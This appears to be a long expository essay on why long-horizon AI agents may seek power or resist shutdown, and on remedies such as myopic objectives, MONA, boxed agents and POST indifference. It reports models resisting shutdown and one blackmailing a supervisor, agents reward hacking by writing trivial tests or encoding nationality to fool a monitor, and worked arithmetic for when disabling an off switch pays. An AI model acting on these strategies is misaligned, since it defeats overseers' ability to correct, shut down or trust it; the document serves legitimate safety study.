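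The building example illustrates the first three steps. Suppose the equipment doubles the speed at which the site makes anything. An agent rewarded for making chairs and an agent rewarded for making bricks should both build it if their tasks last more than 200 steps. An agent rewarded for leaving the site undisturbed should never build it, so building it serves many goals but not all. Longer horizons also justify more kinds of investment, because equipment that brings smaller gains becomes worth building.

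Similar arithmetic applies to staying switched on. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a step and, after each step, has a 0.1% chance of being switched off for good. The agent can spend its first 10 steps disabling the switch, but it earns nothing during those steps.

| Steps that count | Leave the switch alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| 200 | 181.4 | 188.1 |
| 1,000 | 632.3 | 980.1 |

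Disabling the switch becomes the better plan once the task lasts 156 steps. If the task never ends and the agent discounts future reward, the better plan depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, leaving the switch alone is worth 91.0 and disabling it is worth 89.5. At γ = 0.999, leaving it alone is worth about 500 and disabling it about 980. The reward function is the same in every case and has no term for the switch.

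Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero. In their example, the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant has three options:

- A very detailed answer adds 10 points 95% of the time and subtracts 100 otherwise.
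- A moderate answer adds 10 points 90% of the time and subtracts 20 otherwise.
- Asking for more detail always adds 1 point.

The moderate answer has the highest average, at 7 points. But an assistant with 10 points of satisfaction and one round left can't lose more than 10, so the very detailed answer has an expected value of 9, compared with 8 for the moderate one. The assistant therefore chooses the riskier, very detailed answer, and the user bears any loss beyond 10 points.

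With 1,000 rounds left and the same 10 points, the assistant should ask for more detail. The rest of the conversation is then worth more than 5,000 points, so a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of more than 250 points. Asking for ten rounds raises satisfaction as much as one successful answer and gives up at most 90 points. The objective is unchanged, but the longer horizon makes survival worth protecting. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that an agent with a large enough budget can ignore survival and choose the highest average reward, and that the budget required falls as the end approaches.

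### A definition of power

These examples each start from a particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what holds for most goals in a given environment. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take a collection of reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and calculate

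power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (the best value from s − the reward in s)

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent is at a fork. Going left leads to one lasting state, where the agent must stay forever. Going right leads to a room where the agent can choose between two lasting states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

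On the left, the agent gets whatever reward the single state has, which averages 1/2. On the right, it gets the higher of two rewards. The probability that both are below x is x², so the higher one has an average of

∫ x · 2x dx, from 0 to 1, = 2/3.

The left-hand state therefore has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, at any discount factor. When the agent can choose among n lasting states, the power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine states.

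A state adds less power if the agent can visit it but not stay in it. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and a second. The power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and about 0.58 when γ is near 1. It falls because a far-sighted agent can spend only half its time in the second state, while an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by being unable to stay there.

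### Counting reward functions

An agent at the fork that maximizes average reward goes to whichever of the three lasting states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are reached by going right, so going right is optimal for two thirds of random goals.

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to any reward function, random or not, and covers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose the three lasting states, one on the left and two on the right, have rewards of 5, 1 and 0 in some order. The left-hand state has the 5 in two of the six possible orders. Swapping its reward with that of one particular right-hand state turns each of those two into an order that favours going right. In the remaining two orders, the other right-hand state has the 5, so going right is better in four of the six orders.

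The general proof uses the same pairing. If the lasting outcomes of one action include a copy of those of another, swapping the copies pairs each goal that favours the smaller set with a different goal that favours the larger one, so at least as many goals favour the larger set. A model usually represents being switched off as a single lasting state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent can reach several other lasting states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

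This result concerns average reward, where delays don't matter. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that holds at every γ, but it requires everything that can follow one action, including the intermediate steps, to contain a copy of what can follow the other, and few environments are that symmetrical. They also show that if an action strictly seeks more power at γ = 1, it does so for every γ close enough to 1. They conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

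In the fork, a delay can make going right much less likely to be optimal. Suppose the two right-hand states are 100 steps further away than the left-hand one, and the agent earns nothing on the extra steps. The probability that going right is optimal for a random goal is then 2/3 × γ^100. This is 24% at γ = 0.99 and 60% at γ = 0.999, and it exceeds one half only when γ is above about 0.9971.

Adding more lasting states on the right raises the probability that a random goal favours going right, but that probability always stays below γ^100, which is just under 37% at γ = 0.99. Most random goals can favour going right only if γ exceeds about 0.9931, the same threshold as in the building example. Under average reward, the delay has no effect, and two thirds of random goals again favour going right.

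### How the discount factor changes what power is

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the same action can seek power at one discount factor and give it up at another. Consider two halls. The first opens onto ten rooms that all lead to the same final state. The second opens onto only two rooms, but the agent can stay in either. If rewards are random as before, the first hall's power is

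(1 − γ) × 10/11 + γ × 1/2

and the second's is 2/3. When γ is near 0, the first hall has more power, at 0.91. At γ = 0.99 it has about 0.50, so the second has more. They are equal at γ ≈ 0.59.

When γ = 0, the most power-seeking action in a deterministic environment leads to the state with the most possible next states. As γ approaches 1, lasting options matter more. Turner proves that the ranking of states by power stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, much as Blackwell proved for the ranking of policies. Turner suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal agents might gather long-term power.

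At γ = 1, an agent can keep or lose power, but it can't expect any action to increase it. An agent that can build equipment already has access to everything it could do after building, and the 100 steps of building don't affect its average reward. Finishing the equipment can increase the agent's power only if delays matter at least slightly. The formal result at γ = 1 therefore applies more directly to avoiding shutdown than to acquiring resources.

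Optimal agents don't always choose the action that leads to the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, but going north is optimal for only a third of random goals. The northern state gives access to every lasting state that the northeastern one does, and more, but for most goals it is a detour.

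### Optimal policies and trained agents

The theorems describe optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained agents rarely have optimal policies, and in most real tasks they can observe only part of the state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent's limits change which of two states gives it more power. The agent has an astronomically large number of actions. In the first state, half of them lead to one lasting state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to one lasting state, one leads to another, and all the rest lead to a third. An ideal agent has more power in the second state, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But a learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find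 the two rare ones, so its power there is only 1/2. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy it knows. By that measure, an agent also gains power by learning.

Turner's thesis offers a broader reply by extending the results to any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one that a designer can direct towards different outcomes by changing its settings. It also shows that as more power is at stake, a larger share of the settings leads to power-seeking. This removes the assumption of optimality, but the share of settings that lead to power-seeking doesn't establish which settings training is likely to produce.

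### Whether the count predicts anything

Thorstad's objection to the counting is that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act under rearranged values needn't matter. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would produce a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it wouldn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Upbringing makes some values much more likely than others, and training can do the same for an AI agent.

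Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that developers try to specify good rewards, so an arbitrary reward function is a poor guide to the one an agent will get. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. If being switched off is one lasting state and staying on gives access to three others, three quarters of random goals favour staying on. But if the modeller replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of 97 harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep, the same reasoning implies that 97% of random goals favour entering Dreamland and never leaving.

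That conclusion would mean designers can easily make agents harmless. If it's wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between the 97 states, counting states isn't a good way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown. This is a strong objection to predictions based on the count alone, but it doesn't affect the example with the switch, where the agent has one known goal and the result depends on its horizon.

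### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is compatible with almost any goal, including a benevolent one. As Thorstad points out, an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from putting itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or whether power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

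Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep an option open also differs from a tendency to make it as secure as possible. Thorstad reports Gallow's conclusion that showing agents will seek power in a harmful way requires more substantial assumptions about what those agents want.

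An agent's goals can also restrain one another. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values things like fairness and the welfare of others. Someone who expects catastrophe must argue that an agent's other values will be too weak to prevent it.

The horizon affects how strong those values need to be. In the switch example, disabling the switch gains the agent about 348 units over 1,000 steps, so a one-time penalty of 400 in the agent's goal would stop it from doing so. But the gain exceeds 400 at about 1,082 steps and keeps growing, so without discounting, no one-time penalty is large enough for every horizon. A penalty of 1 unit for each step the switch stays disabled would always be enough, because it cancels everything the agent earns in that time. Discounting at γ = 0.999 limits the gain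 to about 480 units, so a one-time penalty larger than that works however long the agent runs.

Much then depends on which values training produces. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys in a game whose goal was to open chests. Thorstad argues that such cases often involve very simple systems and far less misalignment than a catastrophe would require. Language models, by contrast, seem to understand what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a refusal in conversation is only weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task, because a model that can recognise the right answer may not act on it.

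### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* that regulators should prohibit the most capable long-term planning agents, those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. As Osogami (2025) summarises the argument in *Position*, such an agent might "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity" and deceive people in pursuit of its goal. Developers can't safely test for this in the real world, because a failed test could cause the harm they want to prevent. Tests in simulation may also be misleading, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until its release.

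An agent's horizon affects whether it gains from behaving well during tests and waiting for a later opportunity. An agent whose goal covers ten years gives up less than 1% of that time by behaving well during a month of tests, while an agent that cares only about today's results gains nothing from waiting. If a test lasts longer than the goal's horizon, the agent has no later opportunity to wait for, but no practical test lasts ten years.

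Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators treat an agent as dangerous if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have these abilities. Other rules have used similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order from 2023, since repealed, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

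Osogami objects that planning agents get much of their ability from computation they do after training. Adding that computation to the total wouldn't solve the problem, for four reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how it affects ability than they do about training.
- Several organisations can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other.
- An agent can store the results of its reasoning and reuse them later.
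- An agent can train itself on its successful plans and then carry them out with little computation.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. An action is an operation that affects the outside world, such as using an online tool, so private reasoning doesn't count. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of T. Human intervention would start a new sequence. For agents that work together, regulators would count all their connected actions, although Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Osogami offers the proposal as a starting point and leaves open what should count as a single action and how to make agents stop at the limit.

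This rule is useful because a regulator can count actions without knowing the agent's goal or observing the whole state of the world. Its weakness is that it assumes a slightly longer sequence is only slightly more dangerous. In the switch example, the best plan is to leave the switch alone if the horizon is 155 steps, but to disable it if the horizon is 156.

A limit on actions also doesn't shorten the time horizon of the agent's goal, whereas a myopic objective would. Suppose the agent in the building example needs a person's approval to take more than 150 actions. If it expects approval and its goal covers 1,000 steps, it should still begin by building. But the limit would let someone see the half-used equipment at step 150 and ask what it is for.

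If regulators raised the limit by one action a day, going from 1,000 to a million actions would take more than 2,700 years. Osogami wants the rule to delay greater autonomy, but regulators would probably need larger steps, which depend more heavily on the assumption that longer sequences resemble shorter ones.

### Shutdown experiments

Experiments have tested part of the argument by checking whether language models with a task to finish avoid being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a test Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

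Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

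OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers then added instructions to comply with the shutdown:

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives only Grok 4's results for the two stronger instructions.)

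In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind further clarified the stronger request for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. If the models had been resisting in order to keep running, that explanation should have given them more reason to resist. The result fits better with resistance caused by uncertainty about which of two instructions to follow.

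Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts this shows they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Continuing to solve mathematics problems harms nobody, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These points fairly limit what the study can support, but a designer would want a model to stop when asked even if the request was poorly worded, and three of the most capable models usually didn't.

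The variations Thorstad describes changed the instructions but not the horizon, so they don't show whether a model resists more when it has more to lose, as the argument from long horizons predicts. Schlatter and colleagues' design could test this if researchers varied the number of problems left when the warning appears. If models resist to finish more of the task, they should resist more often with 1,000 problems left than with two. If they resist because the instructions conflict, the number should make little difference.

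## Objectives that look only a short way ahead

If a long horizon makes it worthwhile to gather equipment or disable an off switch, a designer can try giving the agent a short one. A myopic objective counts only the results within a short, fixed period. Discounting, by contrast, gives every reward some weight, so a large enough reward far in the future can still change what the agent does now.

Suppose the site in the building example will run for 1,000 steps, but the agent's goal covers only the next 150. With nothing built yet, working earns more over 150 steps than building does, so the agent never builds. A planner that looks only 150 steps ahead makes the same choice even if its goal covers all 1,000 steps.

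The two agents behave differently once both get a faster computer and can plan the full run. The planner with the long goal starts building. The myopic agent can now predict the extra 800 units that building would bring, but its goal gives them no weight, so it keeps working. Low capability is as temporary as short lookahead, since an agent that doesn't know how to build may learn. Training in 150-step episodes limits which results earn a reward, but the agent may still learn a goal that extends beyond the episode.

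An agent with a 150-step objective will still make some investments. If equipment takes 100 steps to build and quadruples earnings, it yields 200 units in the remaining 50 steps, compared with 150 from working throughout, so the agent builds it. If someone has already done 26 of the 100 steps on the original equipment, finishing it yields 2 × 76 = 152 units, which also beats working. In the earlier off-switch example, where disabling the switch takes ten steps, the agent disables it only if the objective counts at least 156 steps. If disabling took one step, 47 would be enough. The designer therefore needs a horizon too short for the agent to benefit from gaining power, and may not know how short that is. A very short horizon is safer here, but it makes the agent much less useful unless the agent has another source of information about which actions will be beneficial later.

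### Foresight from an overseer

In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
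2. The overseer, who may be a person or an AI model, scores the action's immediate result and adds a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what the action actually leads to.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to that total alone.
4. The agent takes its next action and gets a new score, which has no effect on how the algorithm treats the earlier action.

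Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a_i in state s_i that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

where E is the average over what may happen next. MONA trains it to maximize

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The sum of later rewards has gone, and a prediction has taken its place.

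An agent that cares only about its next score will still build equipment if the overseer's approval reflects what the equipment will earn later. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, nothing is built, and each action's score is what it earns immediately plus the overseer's correct estimate of what the best plan could earn afterward. A building step earns 0 and leaves 1,800 units to come. A working step earns 1 but leaves 1,798, because building one step later means 2 fewer units at the end. Building therefore scores 1,800 and working scores 1,799. If the overseer instead expects the site to go on working by hand, either action leaves 999 units to come, so the agent works because that earns 1 more unit now. Any further use the agent knows of for the equipment, good or bad, adds nothing to its score unless the overseer expects it and approves.

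Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no later state or reward. MONA therefore doesn't prevent an agent from gaining by misleading the overseer about a single action, as a chatbot does when it flatters its users.

### Three environments

The experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, and changed only how far back the algorithm carried them.

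In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the score for the code counted ten times as much. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

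A loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its own summary. The task was designed so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on the tone. The monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

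The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. An agent that optimized one step at a time never learned this hack, but agents with longer optimization horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the hack.

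These results show that changing the training signal can be enough to change how an agent behaves. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because both language-model environments had only two steps, and in Camera Dropbox the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. In another environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into the collusion the researchers expected, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

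### Approval that depends on results

Approval can easily end up depending on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the summary's approval score. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though it was still optimizing one step at a time.

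Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, the overseer approves only actions that fit a plan the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive overseer predicts whether an action will help the agent, without having to know how to finish the job. At the other end, the overseer runs the whole task and passes back the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer delegates the judgement to a prediction market, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the hack without understanding it.

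Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing this range with approval learned from examples. One model estimates the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimates the probability of the hack, and the approval is the difference between the two estimates.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
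| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the published figures without replicating the training. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. This could also explain the zero beside it, since an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to hack it either.

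### Whether a myopic agent can compete

One objection to MONA is that developers will not use a method that makes their agents worse. By definition, optimizing total reward directly gives at least as much measured reward as MONA. For example, "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored that move before seeing its outcome would have discouraged it.

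Farquhar and colleagues reply that the overseer's foresight can make up much of the difference. They prove that if the approval equals the value of following some expert's policy after the present action, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. If the approval equals the value of following the best possible policy, the agent is optimal.

The second theorem offers limited reassurance because "optimal" means optimal under the reward the designer wrote down. In Camera Dropbox, the best policy under that reward is to block the camera and score twice, so an overseer who approved actions by their true value under that reward would bring the hack back. MONA is safer because the overseer's judgement differs from the flawed reward. It is competitive to the extent that people can recognise a good step without being able to invent it, which is often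 true of code or a proof but wasn't true of Move 37. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, asks whether this route can lead to AI that is smarter than people. The theorem about experts allows this, but only through improvements whose value an overseer can see one step at a time.

Designers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes by counting the real rewards of the next M steps and using approval for later ones. Both M and how much the agent does in one step matter a great deal. A step has to be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. In the programming task, the agent could still cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

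Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could probably detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. They thought MONA would be useful when even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable. Their example is an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending ransomware. If its developers use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalize it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gets no extra approval for compressing the code, even if the overseer never thought of that trick.

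### Boxed myopic AI

MONA leaves later outcomes out of the training signal. A designer can also arrange the agent's surroundings so that its effects on the outside world cannot influence its reward before the episode ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, BoMAI, which is related to AIXI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

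The argument for safety is short:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has received all the reward for that episode.
4. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is trying to maximize.

This can hold even if the agent is knowledgeable and good at planning. It could know exactly how to take over the outside world but still gain nothing by doing so. It can plan as far ahead as it likes within the episode.

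However, the agent acts on beliefs that it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving the room and, once outside, starting a process that changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one does. They conclude that a safe-looking causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

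To address this, Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the reward depends on outside events has to keep track of those events as well as the room. If each extra memory cell halves a model's initial weight, a model that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. They prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches that of a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes while the agent is still learning.

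The safety proof needs several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models the agent considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that links reward to outside events caused during the episode uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the real setup.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is plausible but has little evidence. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, a result they offer only as a proof of concept. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. For the period before then, they argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it can form elaborate plans for the outside world. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation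 to run.

The sealed room also doesn't make the agent honest. BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover the errors and try again. That is reasonable for a mistaken proof, but less so for a convincing but wrong medical treatment that the operator takes out of the room and uses. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten harm outside the room to get a high reward. They argue that the agent could cause such harm only through the operator, who could prevent it by doing nothing.

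### Long-sighted behaviour from a short objective

BoMAI is myopic by definition, because its algorithm calculates the best actions for the current episode only. Developers can't write a goal into a neural network in this way. They choose a training signal, and the network may learn a goal with a different horizon from the signal's.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test of this. At each step, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

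| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, which gives an average reward of −1/2, while always cooperating would give an average of 0. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cooperate "hidden" if the learner acts as though it weren't there.

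A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still optimizing only its immediate reward. But a learner that habitually cooperates scores 0 and one that habitually defects scores −1/2, so the selection process tends to copy cooperators and replace defectors.

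Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually earns 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, so its data can make cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation close to the intended level in most settings, though it still reached 20% in one with few learners and frequent selection. The method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommenders shift their readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built that simulation so that recommendations change readers,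 it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real services.

The same thing could happen to a developer using MONA. If a company trained several agents this way and kept the one that made the most money over a year, it would be selecting for the long-run outcomes that MONA leaves out.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them. A myopic agent can stumble on the first part of a hack because it earns immediate reward, and then learn the rest. A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. They note that language models write coherent paragraphs although they are initially trained only to predict the next token. A model with a stable character from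 earlier training might similarly pursue a multi-step hack that its later training never rewarded. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones an agent is optimized to find. This seems right for accidents, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of hacks by a model that already has long-term aims.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, the unit a developer would naturally call an episode, from the "incentivized" episode, the period over which training actually rewards results. In Krueger and colleagues' test, a designer would call each step an episode, but selection rewarded behaviour over a longer period. A developer who finds such a mismatch can try to correct the training.

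A goal that extends beyond even the incentivized episode is harder to correct. Carlsmith describes two ways a model might acquire such a goal. It might do so independently of any strategy for doing well in training, for example by learning to value productive sites without learning that only the next 150 steps count. Or training might favour the goal because it motivates the model to score well. Carlsmith argues that a very wide variety of goals would do this if good performance in training helps an AI gain power later.

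A developer can't tell these agents apart by their rewards alone. Suppose the developer trains agents in 150-step episodes that each start with nothing built. An agent that cares only about the episode works throughout and earns 150. An agent that cares about output over many years also works throughout, if it expects developers to modify or discard agents that score less. After release, on a site that will run for 1,000 steps, the first agent keeps working and the second starts to build.

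Carlsmith considers using adversarial training to counter such goals. In the building example, a developer could offer agents a chance to give up some reward now for a benefit after the episode, and penalise any agent that accepts. This would work on an agent that accepts without realising it is in training, but an agent that recognises the test can refuse the offer and keep its long-term goal.

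## Indifference to how long the agent runs

A myopic objective takes away the reason to disable an off switch, but it also takes away the reason to build equipment that pays off slowly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that can still care about distant results but doesn't care how long it runs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete course of states and actions, and its length here is the number of steps before shutdown. The condition has two parts:

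1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

Suppose an agent of this kind prefers more output to less in the building example. Among runs of 1,000 steps, it prefers building first (1,800 units) to working throughout (1,000). Among runs of 150 steps, it prefers working throughout (150) to building first (100). But it has no preference between a 150-step run that produces 150 units and a 1,000-step run that produces 1,800. This agent plans as far ahead as the run lasts, whereas an agent with a 150-step objective would work throughout in both cases.

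### Why the agent must not be indifferent

Someone can lack a preference between two options because they are indifferent or because they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference, so someone indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever one comes with a free coffee. A preferential gap can remain after such an improvement, as it usually does when someone can't decide between two careers and one salary rises by a dollar.

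A POST agent needs preferential gaps between runs of different lengths. If it were indifferent between the short run that earns 150 units and the long run that earns 1,800, raising the short run's output to 151 would make it choose the short run every time, which breaks the second part of the condition. If it were indifferent between the long run and both versions of the short run, it would have to be indifferent between those two versions, but it prefers the one that earns 151.

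An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no single utility function can describe them. The incompleteness is deliberate. Theorems by Thornley and others show that agents often have incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, but these theorems assume complete preferences, as Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

### When the length is uncertain

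Choosing at random between lengths would be a problem if it meant resisting shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world never chooses a length outright. It should give every length some probability, because an agent that gives a length zero probability can't revise that, whatever evidence it sees. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same possible lengths, with different probabilities.

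POST doesn't cover lotteries, so the argument needs a further condition: an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to pay to change their odds. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A POST agent that meets three mild consistency conditions has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths.
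2. It therefore has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.
3. By the condition about costs, it won't pay to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
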